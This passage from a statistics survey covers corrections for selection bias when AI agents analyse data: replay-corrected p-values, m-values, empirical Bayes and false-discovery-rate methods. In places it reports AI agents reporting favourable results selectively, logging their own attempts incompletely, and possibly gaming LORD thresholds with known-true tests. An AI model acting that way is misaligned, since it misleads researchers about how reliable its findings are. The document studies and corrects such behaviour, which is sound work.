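The bootstrap, a standard way of imitating new data, draws rows with replacement, and an agent may react to the repeated rows. If we draw 200 rows this way from 2,000 participants, at least one person appears more than once in over 99.99% of samples. Gunsilius and colleagues prove that the largest possible change in an agent's behaviour, compared with its behaviour on fresh data, equals the probability of such a repeat.

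Drawing participants without replacement avoids repeats. Averaged over all the datasets we might have started from, a subsample of 200 independent participants has exactly the same distribution as a new sample of 200.

But the starting dataset is not a typical one, because it led the agent to choose q, and its subsamples may share the features that made q attractive. Gunsilius and colleagues show that this changes the probability of any choice by at most

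√[(m / 2n) × ln(1/ρ)]

where n is the size of the full dataset, m the size of the subsamples and ρ the probability that the agent chooses q on a full dataset. The bound shrinks to zero as subsamples become a smaller share of the data. With subsamples of one tenth and ρ at 10%, though, it still allows a change of 34 percentage points. The actual distortion may be far smaller, but at the sample sizes researchers normally have, the case for the method rests mostly on simulations.

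### False positives after the correction

Gunsilius and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of data with no real effects. In the simplest test, a short program replaced the agent. It looked at six independent outcomes and reported the one with the smallest p-value 80% of the time and a random one otherwise, so the exact correction is known. The other two ran Luna on the simulated employment trials and on the placebo versions of three published studies described earlier.

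| Data | Datasets | Significant before correction | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six outcomes, known selection rule | 400 | 22% (expected) | 4.2% |
| Simulated employment trials | 99 | 98.0% | 5.1% |
| Placebo versions of real studies | 102 | 97.1% | 5.9% |

A limited number of replays gives only a rough estimate of the corrected p-value, so a finding counts as significant after correction only if the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence band for that p-value is below 0.05. With the known rule, this test gave the same result as the exact correction in 96.2% of datasets with 25 replays per group, and in 99.8% with 1,000.

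The 5.1% rate comes from five false positives in 99 trials, which is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 11%. One placebo study had no false positives in 34 datasets, and the other two had three in 34 each. For a fixed number of replays, the theory guarantees only that the error rate is at most 10% in large samples, though this bound approaches 5% as replays are added. A stricter cutoff for the upper end of the band would lower the bound to 5% but reduce power.

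In the simulated trials, Luna chose its original analysis again in 10.1% of favourable subsamples and 0.31% of unfavourable ones. The median multiplier was 19, so a typical finding would need a reported p-value below about 0.0026 to stay under 0.05 after correction.

Such a multiplier is hard to estimate precisely. Each dataset had 400 replays on unfavourable subsamples, so a match rate of 0.31% gives about one match. The 95% intervals for the corrected p-value averaged 0.71 in width, out of a possible 1. In 19 of the 99 trials, no replay matched the original analysis, and the method then treats the finding as not significant. On tasks this open, we can use the replay to judge whether a finding survives, but the corrected p-value is too imprecise to mean much.

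### Power to detect real effects

In other simulated trials, the programme did raise employment after twelve months. The table benchmarks the replay test against a test of employment chosen in advance and against the agent's own program run on new datasets with the same effect.

| True effect on employment | Test chosen in advance | Agent's program on new data | Replay test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.2 points | 78.8% | 67.9% | 49.5% |
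| 9.6 points | 99.0% | 98.0% | 87.9% |

The correction loses a good deal of power when the effect is moderate. With the smaller effect, 49 of 99 findings survived, but the reported rates imply that all 49 concerned outcomes the programme had really changed. Luna had chosen an unaffected outcome in 12 trials, and the correction removed all 12.

A holdout would lose about as much power, since a test on half the data would detect the smaller effect only about half the time. The agent would also first have to find the right outcome in the other half. Gunsilius and colleagues did not run this comparison, but their method appears to do no worse than an even split while letting the agent see every row. A researcher who can run the agent only a few times would still be better off with a holdout.

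### Immigration and the minimum wage

Luna's analysis of immigration and welfare used survey answers from 154,921 people in 46 countries. It reported that support for government help to the unemployed was 4.6 points lower, on a 100-point scale, where the immigrant share of the population was 10 percentage points higher (p = 0.0123). Gunsilius and colleagues replayed Luna on 500 favourable and 500 unfavourable random sets of 16 countries.

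Luna chose the same analysis in 79 of the favourable sets and 32 of the unfavourable ones, so a₁ is 0.158 and a₀ is 0.064. Then

corrected p = (0.0123 × 0.158) / (0.0123 × 0.158 + 0.9877 × 0.064) ≈ 0.030

The multiplier is 2.42. The upper end of the confidence band is also below 0.05, so the finding survives.

Luna had compared six welfare policies and reported the one with the clearest result. A Bonferroni correction for six tests would give a p-value of 0.074, which is not significant. If an agent chooses from a fixed list of K analyses and all their null hypotheses are true, the average multiplier from rerunning, weighted by how often the agent chooses each analysis, is at most K. Bonferroni therefore overcorrects an analysis that the agent often reports regardless of its result. It can undercorrect one that the agent reports rarely and mostly when it is significant.

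The minimum-wage data cover 410 fast-food restaurants. Luna estimated that New Jersey's minimum-wage increase raised employment by 2.97 full-time-equivalent workers per restaurant, not counting managers. Card and Krueger's original estimate, which included managers, was 2.30, with a p-value of 0.055. Gunsilius and colleagues replayed each of four agents about 3,000 times on subsamples of 150 restaurants.

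| Agent | Reported p-value | Chosen again, favourable | Chosen again, unfavourable | Multiplier | Corrected p-value (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 0.025 | 12.6% | 7.2% | 1.72 | 0.043 (0.052) |
| GPT-6.1-Terra | 0.028 | 23.4% | 12.7% | 1.79 | 0.051 (0.058) |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.027 | 18.1% | 8.9% | 1.98 | 0.053 (0.062) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.041 | 90.2% | 90.4% | 1.00 | 0.041 (0.042) |

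Sonnet reported the largest p-value, but only its finding survives the correction, because Sonnet made the same choice whether or not the result looked good. The three GPT models were nearly twice as likely to report their analysis when the result looked good.

These multipliers are far below the 19 in the simulated trials. The prompt named the question and the research design, which left fewer analyses to choose from. Luna also had something like a default measure of employment. It used its original measure in 39% of the replays where another would have given a smaller p-value.

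### Where the correction can fail

The correction assumes that the p-value multiplier estimated on small subsamples also holds for the full dataset. This is the assumption most likely to fail unnoticed. Suppose an agent compares two outcomes and reports the one with the stronger positive result. Outcome A has no effect, outcome B has a real effect of two standard errors, and their estimates are independent. If the agent reports A with a one-sided p-value of 0.01, the correct multiplier is about 9.4, because A rarely beats B unless its estimate is well above zero by chance. In subsamples one tenth the size, B's effect is only 0.63 standard errors, so the agent reports A about a third of the time and the multiplier falls to 3.0. Rerunning the agent on these subsamples would give a corrected p-value of 0.03, when it should be 0.09.

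Gunsilius and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, which other subsampling methods share and more replays cannot fix. They checked the replay against exact answers when Luna followed known rules on a fixed menu of regressions. Under the rule that imitated a client's pressure, the replay raised a p-value of 0.026 to 0.37, close to the exact 0.35. But the exact value also came from subsamples, so the check does not cover the step to the full dataset. The trials with a real effect are more reassuring, because the replay rejected all 12 wrong outcomes.

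The method also requires a prompt chosen without looking at the data. Suppose a user's prompt tells Daley and colleagues' A/B testing agent to leave out an inconvenient date. Every replay would then leave it out, so the multiplier would be close to 1 and the p-value would barely change, even though the user had selected the result. The same happens when a researcher reads a first report and asks for another specification. Liu and colleagues' method likewise doesn't cover researchers' subjective choices, because nobody can replay them.

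The agent must also choose the same analysis reasonably often. Gunsilius and colleagues allow open-ended prompts such as "find me something interesting", but warn that the agent may then choose among so many analyses that any one of them rarely recurs, and a useful estimate may need very many replays. Their theory excludes only cases where the chance of choosing the analysis shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows. Long searches for a predictive model have this problem too. Shin's three searches started from the same script and instructions but ended with three different forecasting methods, so a replay would almost never produce the same program. A holdout is better for such searches.

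The method also needs independent units, so each subsample must keep all of a person's or a country's rows together, as with a holdout. It does not yet cover maps or time series, including forecasting data, because neighbouring observations are related. The immigration study meets the condition only roughly, since its 46 countries are not independent draws from a large population and each subsample of 16 contains more than a third of them.

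Gunsilius and colleagues also make an assumption they call "trust your agent". The agent's program must compute what the agent says it computes, and the agent's description and its judgement of each match must be accurate. The replay does not detect a coding error, because every run of the faulty program repeats it. For the minimum-wage study, they had a stronger model, GPT-6.1-Sol, check Luna's matches, and it could not settle 15 of 3,000.

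The correction also doesn't account for an agent that tries several kinds of standard error for the same regression and reports the smallest p-value. The matching ignores how an agent calculates its standard errors, and the theory assumes one fixed procedure for each analysis. Gunsilius and colleagues leave this problem for later work.

Cost limits how widely researchers can use the method. Correcting a single p-value costs about $400 with 240 replays and $1,075 with 640, at the $1.68 per run in Miao and colleagues' experiment. Researchers have to fix the number of replays beforehand, because adding more until the upper bound drops below 0.05 would reintroduce selection. The replays also need the same model version and settings as the original run, so a finding may become impossible to check once the provider withdraws the model.

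The replay corrects the p-value but not the estimate, so the 4.6 points in the immigration study may still be too large because of the winner's curse. A researcher could in principle obtain a confidence interval by repeating the correction for many possible effect sizes, but this would take more computation.

### The m-value

The m-value, which Miao and colleagues propose, also relies on rerunning agents, but it keeps the data fixed and varies the analysis. They define it as

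m = 2 × the smaller of P(T ≤ t) and P(T ≥ t)

where t is the reported result, such as a z-score, and T is the result of an analysis drawn at random from a pool of defensible analyses of the same data. If 15 of 1,000 analyses in the pool have a z-score at or below the reported one, m is 0.03.

| Measure | Data | Analysis | Meaning of a small value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary p-value | Vary | Fixed in advance | The result would be rare if there were no effect |
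| Replay-corrected p-value | Vary | Chosen by the agent from the same prompt | The result would be rare among datasets that lead the agent to this analysis, if there were no effect |
| m-value | Fixed | Vary with the persona in the prompt | Few other analyses of these data give so extreme a result |

Miao and colleagues build the pool with a procedure they call Agentic Bootstrap. To study immigration and welfare, they ran 60 agents, 20 each with pro-immigration, anti-immigration and neutral personas. Each agent logged 100 analyses, and a reviewing agent removed those with major errors, which left 4,392. The middle 95% of their z-scores ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so defensible analyses of these data can show a strongly negative effect or a significantly positive one. Measured in effect size, this range was 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval from a single analysis.

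They then computed m-values for 897 analyses by 42 human teams. One team reported a z-score of −12.2, an overwhelming result by the usual standard, but its m-value was 0.03. Of the human results, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected from random draws from the pool. The share was 40% among statistically significant human results and 16.7% among the agents' significant results.

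Miao and colleagues see this excess as a sign of selective reporting. It could also arise if human teams choose from a different set of analyses than agents do, and about a fifth of the human analyses used a type of model that no agent had tried. The pool is also not a neutral sample, because each agent saw its earlier results before deciding what to try next. The choice of agent matters less, since 93% of the human results stayed on the same side of the 0.05 threshold when Miao and colleagues rebuilt the pool with Codex.

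The m-value is far cheaper than a replay because the pool cost about $100 and can be reused for every claim about that question. But it depends on the personas. Gunsilius and colleagues note that adding an extremely anti-immigration persona could make an unusual negative result look typical without any change to the result or the data. The m-value and the replay can also disagree. About 12% of the 811 analyses in a pool from Luna were at least as negative as its immigration finding, which gives the unremarkable m-value of 0.23 reported earlier. In the replay, however, Luna was 2.42 times as likely to report that finding when it looked good.

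*When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) varies the analysis without personas. Agents list the choices an analyst could reasonably make differently, check that each option is valid, and run the combinations systematically. Across ten published studies, some conclusions became stronger, some were hard to sustain, and others depended on particular choices. Like the m-value, this method measures how robust a conclusion is to the analyst's decisions. Neither can correct a p-value for selection, because both use only one sample, and a chance pattern in that sample may appear in most defensible analyses of it.

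## Do Bayesian and empirical Bayes methods remove the need for correction?

Replays, wider intervals and conditional tests all correct for the distortion that selection causes. Many Bayesian statisticians hold that a proper analysis has no such distortion. Bayesian inference starts from a prior, a probability distribution for the unknown quantity before the data arrive, and combines it with the data to get a posterior distribution. The statistician Philip Dawid argued in 1994 that posterior distributions "are already fully conditioned on the data", so the posterior for a quantity is the same whether the analyst chose that quantity before or after seeing the results. Anyone who has all the scores already knows which candidate won, so its win adds no information.

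*A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s* (Senn, 2008) shows this with a simulation of drug experiments. The true effects have a variance of 1 and the measurements add noise with a variance of 4, so the posterior mean is 1/(1 + 4), or one fifth, of the measured effect. Each run simulated ten drugs. In 500 runs Senn picked one at random, and in another 500 he picked the one with the highest measurement. The slope relating true effects to measured ones was 0.19 for the random picks and 0.20 for the drugs with the highest measurements. A drug with a measured effect of 4 therefore had a true effect of about 0.8 on average, whichever way it was picked.

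The argument holds only if the prior describes the process that generates the candidates, as it does by construction in the simulation. Many analysts instead use a flat prior, which treats all values as equally plausible. The posterior interval is then the same as the ordinary confidence interval, so the best of 1,000 coin-flip classifiers would again get an interval from 52% to 58%.

Yekutieli (2008), in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, simulated 100,000 effects, most of them close to zero, and selected the 932 whose measurements were furthest from zero. The 95% intervals based on the true prior contained 95.3% of the selected effects. The 95% intervals based on a flat prior contained 95.1% of all 100,000 effects but only 65.4% of the selected ones.

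In a comment on Senn's *Dawid's Selection Paradox* (2013), Dawid also warned that when the analyst chooses the quantity after seeing the data, the sensitivity of the result to the prior "can be enormously inflated". In an example from Senn's 2008 paper, the best of 100 drugs has a measured effect of 3, the others average 1, and the noise variance is half the prior variance. Under a prior in which the drugs are unrelated, the estimate for the best drug is 2, however many drugs the experiment included. If the drugs belong to one chemical class and tend to resemble one another, Senn's formula gives an estimate between about 1.0 and 2.2, depending on how strong a resemblance the analyst assumes.

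### When the same effect is measured repeatedly

Yekutieli argues that whether a correct prior is enough depends on how the selection works. In one of his examples, students' abilities have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and a test score adds noise with a variance of 1. A college admits students who score above 0. For an admitted student with a score of 1, the best prediction of ability is 0.5, the same as it would be without selection. Here selection acts on pairs of abilities and scores, so Dawid's argument applies.

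In a second version, each student's ability stays fixed and only scores above 0 count, as if students could retake the test until they passed and the college saw only the passing score. The best prediction for a score of 1 is then 0.10. The posterior has to allow for how easily each ability level leads to a passing score:

adjusted posterior ∝ prior × likelihood / P(selected | true value)

Both situations can arise in an automated search. An agent that tries 1,000 ideas once each and reports the best is like the college admitting students. An agent that tests one idea on sample after sample until the score looks good is like the student retaking the test. Senn gives a similar example in which someone takes 200 measurements of one drug, splits them into ten batches and reports the batch with the highest average. A Bayesian has to account for the other nine batches, because they contain information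 about the same drug.

The adjustment uses the same truncated distributions as the conditional methods described earlier, and it can produce intervals just as wide. With a flat prior and a rule that selected only values above 3.11, the adjusted interval for a measurement of 3.40 ran from −15.4 to 3.9.

*Inferactive data analysis* (2017) extends the approach to an analyst who queries the data several times before settling on a model and a prior. Using the formula then requires the probability of those query results for every possible true value, which nobody can calculate when the analyst is a coding agent.

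### Estimating the prior from all the candidates

Someone who runs a long search rarely knows the right prior, but empirical Bayes methods estimate it from the scores of all the candidates. Efron's *Bayes, Oracle Bayes and Empirical Bayes* traces some of the ideas to the statistician Herbert Robbins in the 1950s.

Suppose an agent tries 10,000 classifiers on a yes-or-no question and scores each on 1,000 cases. We convert each score to a z-score relative to 50% accuracy. If all the classifiers were guessing, the z-scores would have a variance of 1. Suppose their mean is 0 but their variance is 1.25. Noise accounts for 1 of that variance and real differences between the classifiers account for the other 0.25, which is our estimate of the prior variance.

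If the true values follow a normal distribution, the posterior mean of each candidate is its z-score times

0.25 / (0.25 + 1) = 0.2

The highest of 10,000 z-scores would be about 4.3, or an accuracy of 56.8%. It shrinks to 0.86, or 51.4%. The posterior variance is also 0.2, so the 95% interval is 0.86 ± 1.96 × √0.2, or −0.02 to 1.74, which is an accuracy of 50.0% to 52.7%. The ordinary interval, 2.3 to 6.3, does not overlap with it. If the variance of the z-scores had been 1, the estimated prior variance would have been zero, and every classifier would have shrunk to 50%.

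This calculation shrinks every score by the same factor, which is wrong if a few candidates are much better than the rest. Suppose 1% of the 10,000 candidates have a true z-score of 5 and the others have 0. The variance is again about 1.25, so the method shrinks a top score of 7.5 to about 1.5, with an interval from 0.7 to 2.4 that misses the true value of 5.

Efron (2008), in *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model*, presents a model for such cases, which he developed for experiments that test thousands of genes at once. A share π₀ of the candidates has no effect, and their z-scores have the density f₀(z). The density of all the z-scores together is f(z), which we can estimate from the full list. The probability that a candidate with a score of z has no effect is then

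π₀ f₀(z) / f(z)

If 1% of candidates have real effects, each with an expected z-score of 5, a candidate with an observed z-score of 3 has an 89% chance of being null, even though its one-sided p-value is 0.0013. At a z-score of 4, the chance is 5%. Search pipelines can use these probabilities to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those reported.

Tweedie's formula gives the shrunken estimate without assuming any shape for the prior:

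E(true value | z) = z + (d/dz) log f(z)

The formula follows from the definition of f, which averages the normal curve φ(z − θ) over the unknown prior for θ. The slope of φ(z − θ) at z is (θ − z)φ(z − θ). Averaging this slope over the prior and dividing by f(z) gives the slope of the logarithm of f, which equals the posterior mean of θ minus z. In the first example, f is normal with a variance of 1.25, so the slope of its logarithm is −z/1.25, and the formula again gives 0.2z. Where high scores cluster, the density falls more slowly, and the formula shrinks those scores less.

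*Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011), also by Efron, credits the formula to Robbins and proposes it as a correction for the largest estimates. According to *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse*, geneticists apply it by sorting z-scores into bins of equal width and estimating the density from the bins. The density is hard to estimate around the winner's score because the bins there are nearly empty, so its slope depends heavily on the curve the researcher fits.

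### Intervals that are too narrow

One objection to empirical Bayes is that it uses the data twice, once to estimate the prior and again to compute the posterior. The posterior formula treats the estimated prior as known, so its intervals are too narrow. With 10,000 candidates this hardly matters, since the prior variance in the example is estimated as 0.25, give or take 0.035. With 100 candidates, the margin is 0.35, which is too wide to rule out a prior variance of zero.

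The statistician Carl Morris proposed a correction, which García Rasines and Young (2022), in *Empirical Bayes and Selective Inference*, describe. For p candidates and a shrinkage factor B, the interval becomes

Bz ± 1.96 × √(B + 2[z(1 − B)]² / (p − 2))

With 10,000 candidates, the correction barely changes the winner's interval. With 100 candidates and the same variances, the top z-score would be about 2.8, and the correction would widen the winner's interval from (−0.32, 1.44) to (−0.52, 1.64). *Selective Inference*, a set of lecture slides by García Rasines, describes another remedy, which divides the candidates into groups and computes the intervals for each group with a prior estimated from the other groups.

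Morris's correction still assumes that the true values follow a normal distribution. Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller (2020), in *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals*, prove that without this assumption, a nominal 95% interval can have coverage as low as 74%. Worst-case coverage falls as shrinkage increases. It stays above 90% if the shrinkage factor is at least 0.3, but the factor in our example is 0.2, for which their formula gives 88%.

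They keep the shrunken estimate and widen the interval enough to make it valid for any prior with the estimated variance. The table shows the methods applied to the top z-score of 4.3.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.3 | 2.3 to 6.3 |
| Bonferroni for 10,000 candidates | 4.3 | −0.3 to 8.9 |
| Empirical Bayes with a normal prior | 0.86 | −0.02 to 1.74 |
| Robust empirical Bayes, using only the prior variance | 0.86 | −0.6 to 2.3 |

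Researchers can narrow the robust interval by also estimating how heavy the tails of the prior are. If the true values are normally distributed, the resulting interval is at most about 11% longer than one that assumes a normal prior, for shrinkage factors of 0.1 or more.

Armstrong and colleagues applied the method to estimates of how growing up in each of 595 areas of the United States affects a child's later income. The estimates were so noisy that the average shrinkage factor was about 0.09 for children from poorer families. The robust 90% intervals extended an average of $160 a year either side of the estimate, compared with $643 for ordinary intervals. Intervals based on a normal prior were even shorter, but they could have missed the true effect in up to 23% of cases instead of the intended 10%.

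The robust guarantee is an average over all the candidates, so 95% of the 10,000 intervals will contain their true values, but the winner's interval may be among the other 5%. In the example where 1% of candidates have a true z-score of 5, the robust interval for the top score runs from about 0.1 to 3.0, which does not include 5. Armstrong and colleagues give a further correction for candidates selected because their scores fall in a certain range. It requires an estimate of how much the true values vary within that range, and there may be little data for this at the top, since only about two of the 10,000 z-scores in our first example exceed 4.

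Even with the correct prior, Bayesian intervals have their stated coverage only on average over the possible true values. García Rasines shows that selection makes coverage vary much more from one true value to another. An unadjusted posterior therefore does not provide the conditional validity that Neufeld and colleagues prefer.

### Candidates bred from earlier winners

Empirical Bayes also assumes that the candidates are exchangeable, meaning that nothing but their scores distinguishes them beforehand. In an agent's search, later candidates are usually edits of earlier winners. However, Armstrong and colleagues show that their intervals remain valid for related candidates as long as the estimates of the prior's variance and tails are accurate.

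The greater problem is that small edits to a lucky classifier score well by the same luck. Suppose an agent tries 1,000 classifiers that guess at random, keeps the best one, with a z-score of 3.24, and makes 1,000 small edits to it that each change about 1% of its answers. The edits also score about 3.2 on the same cases, although their true value is 0. The log then contains 2,000 z-scores with a mean of 1.6 and a variance of about 3.1. Empirical Bayes treats the extra variance as real differences between candidates and shrinks the winner's z-score only from 3.24 to 2.7, which gives an estimated accuracy of 54.3% when the true accuracy is 50%.

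Giving each generation or family of candidates its own prior, as Senn does for chemical classes, does not help here, because all the edits share the same error and so agree with one another. Scoring each new generation on fresh cases does help, since the edits would then score about 50% on average. If fresh data are scarce, the researcher can estimate the prior from only the first 1,000 candidates, which the agent wrote before it saw any scores. That prior would correctly shrink the winner's estimate to zero, but it would shrink later candidates' estimates too far if the search had made real progress.

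### Missing attempts

The estimated prior is also wrong if the log leaves out failures. If the agent in the first example records only classifiers with a z-score above 2, the log contains about 370 of the 10,000. These z-scores have a mean of 2.45 and a variance of 0.16, which is less than noise alone would produce in a full list. The method therefore estimates no difference among the candidates and shrinks every estimate to 2.45, including the winner's, which should be 0.86.

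If the cutoff is known, the researcher can correct for it by fitting a truncated distribution to the recorded scores. But an agent's omissions usually don't follow a cutoff. The agent may abandon an idea after looking at a plot, or test three versions of a script and log one. An evaluator that records every score automatically, outside the agent's control, captures much more of the search than the agent's own report. Missing results are less of a problem in genetics, because a study usually tests a fixed list of markers and keeps all the results.

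### Choosing models by marginal likelihood

Machine-learning researchers also use the term empirical Bayes for a way of tuning or choosing models. They compare models by marginal likelihood, the probability that a model gives to the observed data when we average over its prior:

p(data | model) = ∫ p(data | θ, model) p(θ | model) dθ

A flexible model can fit many datasets, so it gives each a low probability. The marginal likelihood therefore penalises needless flexibility and requires no validation data.

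The best of the 1,000 coin-flip classifiers gets 551 of 1,000 cases right. If the classifier is guessing, this result has a probability of 0.00014. Under a second model, in which its accuracy is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, each possible number of correct answers has a probability of 1/1,001. The second model's marginal likelihood is about 7 times as high, which is mild evidence of skill compared with the p-value of about 0.0006.

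The ratio of 7 does not account for the other 999 classifiers. That correction has to come from the prior probability that a given classifier has any skill. If the researcher expects about one in 1,000 to have skill, the odds that the winner does are only about 7 to 1,000. A language model could supply such probabilities for candidate programs, much as Bertran and colleagues suggest weighting descriptions of strategies by how likely a model is to write them. But a model that has read published results on the same dataset would give high probabilities to candidates known to fit that dataset, and the analysis would count that evidence twice.

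The Automatic Statistician, which David Duvenaud, James Lloyd and colleagues began in 2013, uses marginal likelihood to guide its search for a model. It models data with Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over curves. Each process has a kernel, a formula that determines whether the curves tend to be smooth, periodic or steadily rising. The program starts with a few simple kernels, combines the best one with others by addition or multiplication, and repeats. To score a kernel, it tunes the settings to maximise the marginal likelihood, then subtracts a penalty for the number of settings. When the search ends, it writes a report in English describing the patterns it found, such as a rising trend with a yearly cycle.

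The winning kernel still has the highest of many noisy scores, and intervals computed from it alone don't account for the other kernels that fit nearly as well. A Bayesian can instead average the predictions of all the kernels, weighting each kernel by its posterior probability.

Tuning can also undo the penalty for flexibility. In the coin-flip example, a researcher could adjust the second model's prior until it puts all its weight on an accuracy of 55.1%. The model's marginal likelihood would then be 183 times that of the guessing model, up from 7, although the classifier is no better. Overfitting of this kind is usually mild when a model has a few settings and a lot of data, but an agent that writes its own models can add any number of settings.

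*Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi et al., 2022) criticizes the marginal likelihood more broadly. The marginal likelihood measures how well a model predicts the data from its prior alone, while users usually care how well the trained model predicts new data. A model with a vague prior can have a low marginal likelihood and still predict new data very well after training. The paper proposes a conditional marginal likelihood, which updates the prior on part of the data and scores the model on the rest. This is closer to what users care about, but it reintroduces a validation set, and an agent that picks the best of thousands of such scores is again exposed to the winner's curse.

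## How can a pipeline that tests thousands of hypotheses limit its false findings?

An agent that can test a hypothesis in minutes can test thousands in a night, and at that scale even valid tests produce many false findings. Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, simulated a pipeline that tests 2,000 hypotheses at the 5% level, 200 of which have a real effect. The pipeline found about 128 of the real effects, but about 90 of the other 1,800 hypotheses also came out significant, so 41% of its findings were false.

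A Bonferroni correction would remove nearly all the false findings, along with most of the real ones. Other methods allow a few false findings but limit their share of all findings.

### Any false finding, or a small share of them

The family-wise error rate is the chance that a pipeline reports at least one false finding, and the Bonferroni correction limits this rate. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false findings among those reported. If R is the number of findings and V the number of false ones,

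FDR = E[V / max(R, 1)]

The maximum in the formula makes the share of false findings zero when there are no findings. If a pipeline with an FDR of 5% reports 200 findings, about ten of them will be false, so it almost certainly has at least one false finding.

If none of the hypotheses is true, every finding is false, so the false discovery rate (FDR) equals the probability of reporting at least one false finding. A pipeline that keeps its FDR at or below 5% therefore reports a finding in at most 5% of such runs.

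Robertson, Wason and Ramdas (2022), in *Online multiple hypothesis testing*, note that clinical trials usually limit the family-wise error rate, partly because regulators require it, while genetics studies commonly limit the FDR. The FDR suits a pipeline whose findings all go on to a follow-up experiment. The family-wise error rate is safer if a single false finding could do serious harm.

### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

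Benjamini and Hochberg proposed the standard method for limiting the FDR in 1995. The researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank k with k × 0.05 / m. The procedure reports the last p-value that is within its limit and every smaller one. Suppose a pipeline has tested ten hypotheses:

| Rank | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Bonferroni limit |
|---|---|---|---|
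| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.020 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | 0.005 |
| 6 | 0.09 | 0.030 | 0.005 |

The other four p-values, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, are also above their limits. Benjamini–Hochberg reports five findings and Bonferroni reports two.

The limits come from comparing the number of small p-values expected by chance with the number observed. If all ten hypotheses were null, about 10 × 0.025 = 0.25 of them would have a p-value of 0.025 or less, on average. The pipeline has five p-values that small, and 0.25 is 5% of five. A p-value above its own limit can still pass if a larger one is within its limit. If the third had been 0.016, for example, the procedure would still report it because the fifth is within its limit.

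The procedure also works for screening. *Model-free selective inference and its applications to drug discovery* computes a p-value for each compound from the predictions of any machine-learning model, then applies a threshold of this kind to shortlist compounds.

The 5% is an average over many runs of the pipeline, and the share of false findings in one run can be much higher. If there are few hypotheses or the tests are strongly correlated, Robertson and colleagues suggest limiting the chance that this share exceeds, say, 10%. The 5% also applies only to the whole list, so if a reader picks the three most surprising findings out of 100, all three could be false.

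### Hypotheses that arrive one at a time

Benjamini–Hochberg needs all the p-values at once, but an agent usually decides what to test next after seeing earlier results. Suppose the pipeline above tests ten more hypotheses, and all their p-values are above 0.1. With 20 tests, the limits are half as high, so the procedure reports only two findings, and the agent has to withdraw three that it may already have built on.

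Online methods make a final decision on each hypothesis as it arrives. The simplest, alpha-spending, divides the 5% among all future tests, for example by giving test t a threshold of 0.05 / [t(t+1)]. The hundredth test then has a threshold of about 0.000005, and later thresholds are even lower.

Foster and Stine proposed alpha-investing in 2008, which lets a pipeline regain part of its used error budget when it makes a discovery. *Generalized Alpha Investing* (2013) gives the rule. A test at level a that finds nothing reduces the budget by a / (1 − a), and a discovery adds up to 0.05. Suppose the budget starts at 0.0475 and the pipeline tests at the 0.01 level. Two failures reduce the budget by 0.0101 each, to 0.0273, and a discovery on the third test raises it to as much as 0.0773. Without any discovery, the pipeline could run only four such tests.

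*SAFFRON* (2018) notes that the original version provably controls only the marginal FDR, which is the average number of false findings divided by the average number of findings. The two rates can differ greatly. If half of a pipeline's runs each report one false finding and the other half each report 99 true ones, its marginal FDR is 0.5 / 50, or 1%, while its FDR is 50%.

LORD, which Javanmard and Montanari introduced, controls the FDR itself if the p-values are independent. It sets each threshold according to how long ago the earlier discoveries occurred. In an example from Sargsyan, five hypotheses arrive in turn:

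| Test | p-value | LORD threshold | Discovery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00009 | 0.00027 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.04784 | 0.00247 | No |
| 3 | 0.00001 | 0.00057 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.32467 | 0.00290 | No |
| 5 | 0.13846 | 0.00093 | No |

The threshold rises about ninefold after the first discovery and then falls until the next one. With the same settings, a pipeline that has found nothing in 999 tests has a threshold of about 0.0000002 for the next, far stricter than the Bonferroni threshold of 0.00005 for 1,000 tests. An agent could also raise its threshold by testing things it already knows to be true. The FDR would stay below 5%, but the other discoveries on the list would be less reliable.

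Later methods waste less of the budget. *SAFFRON* uses the large p-values so far to estimate how many of the tested hypotheses were null, and adjusts its thresholds accordingly. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) uses SAFFRON to keep a running list of confirmed side effects. ADDIS, described in *Online error control for platform trials* (2022), also discards the hypotheses with the largest p-values.

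The next table compares four methods on Sargsyan's simulation of 2,000 hypotheses. Sargsyan ran the uncorrected test and LORD, and the other two rows follow from the same assumptions.

| Method | Real effects found, of 200 | False findings |
|---|---|---|
| Each test at 5% | 128 | 90 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | about 79 | about 4 |
| LORD | 58 | fewer than 1 |
| Bonferroni | about 41 | about 0.05 |

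Deciding immediately therefore costs about 20 real effects compared with waiting for all the p-values.

### E-values and stopping early

LORD and related procedures are used to select which hypotheses to report, but they require valid evidence for each hypothesis. An agent often gathers that evidence in stages and decides after each stage whether to continue. Ordinary p-values are not valid when used this way. If an agent tests a true null hypothesis after each of five equal batches of data and stops as soon as p is 0.05 or less, it reports a false finding about 14% of the time.

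E-values allow early stopping. An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. In that case, it can reach 20 at most 5% of the time, since otherwise its average would exceed 1. An e-value of 20 or more is therefore significant at the 5% level.

An e-value can be understood as the payout of a $1 bet against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the bettor cannot expect to make money. The bettor can stake the whole payout on the next batch of data, which multiplies the e-values together.

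Suppose three batches give e-values of 5, 0.8 and 10. A bettor who starts with $1 has $5 after the first batch, $5 × 0.8 = $4 after the second, and $4 × 10 = $40 after the third. This is above the $20 needed to reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level, so the agent can reject it. The agent could also have stopped after the second batch without a finding, or collected a fourth batch.

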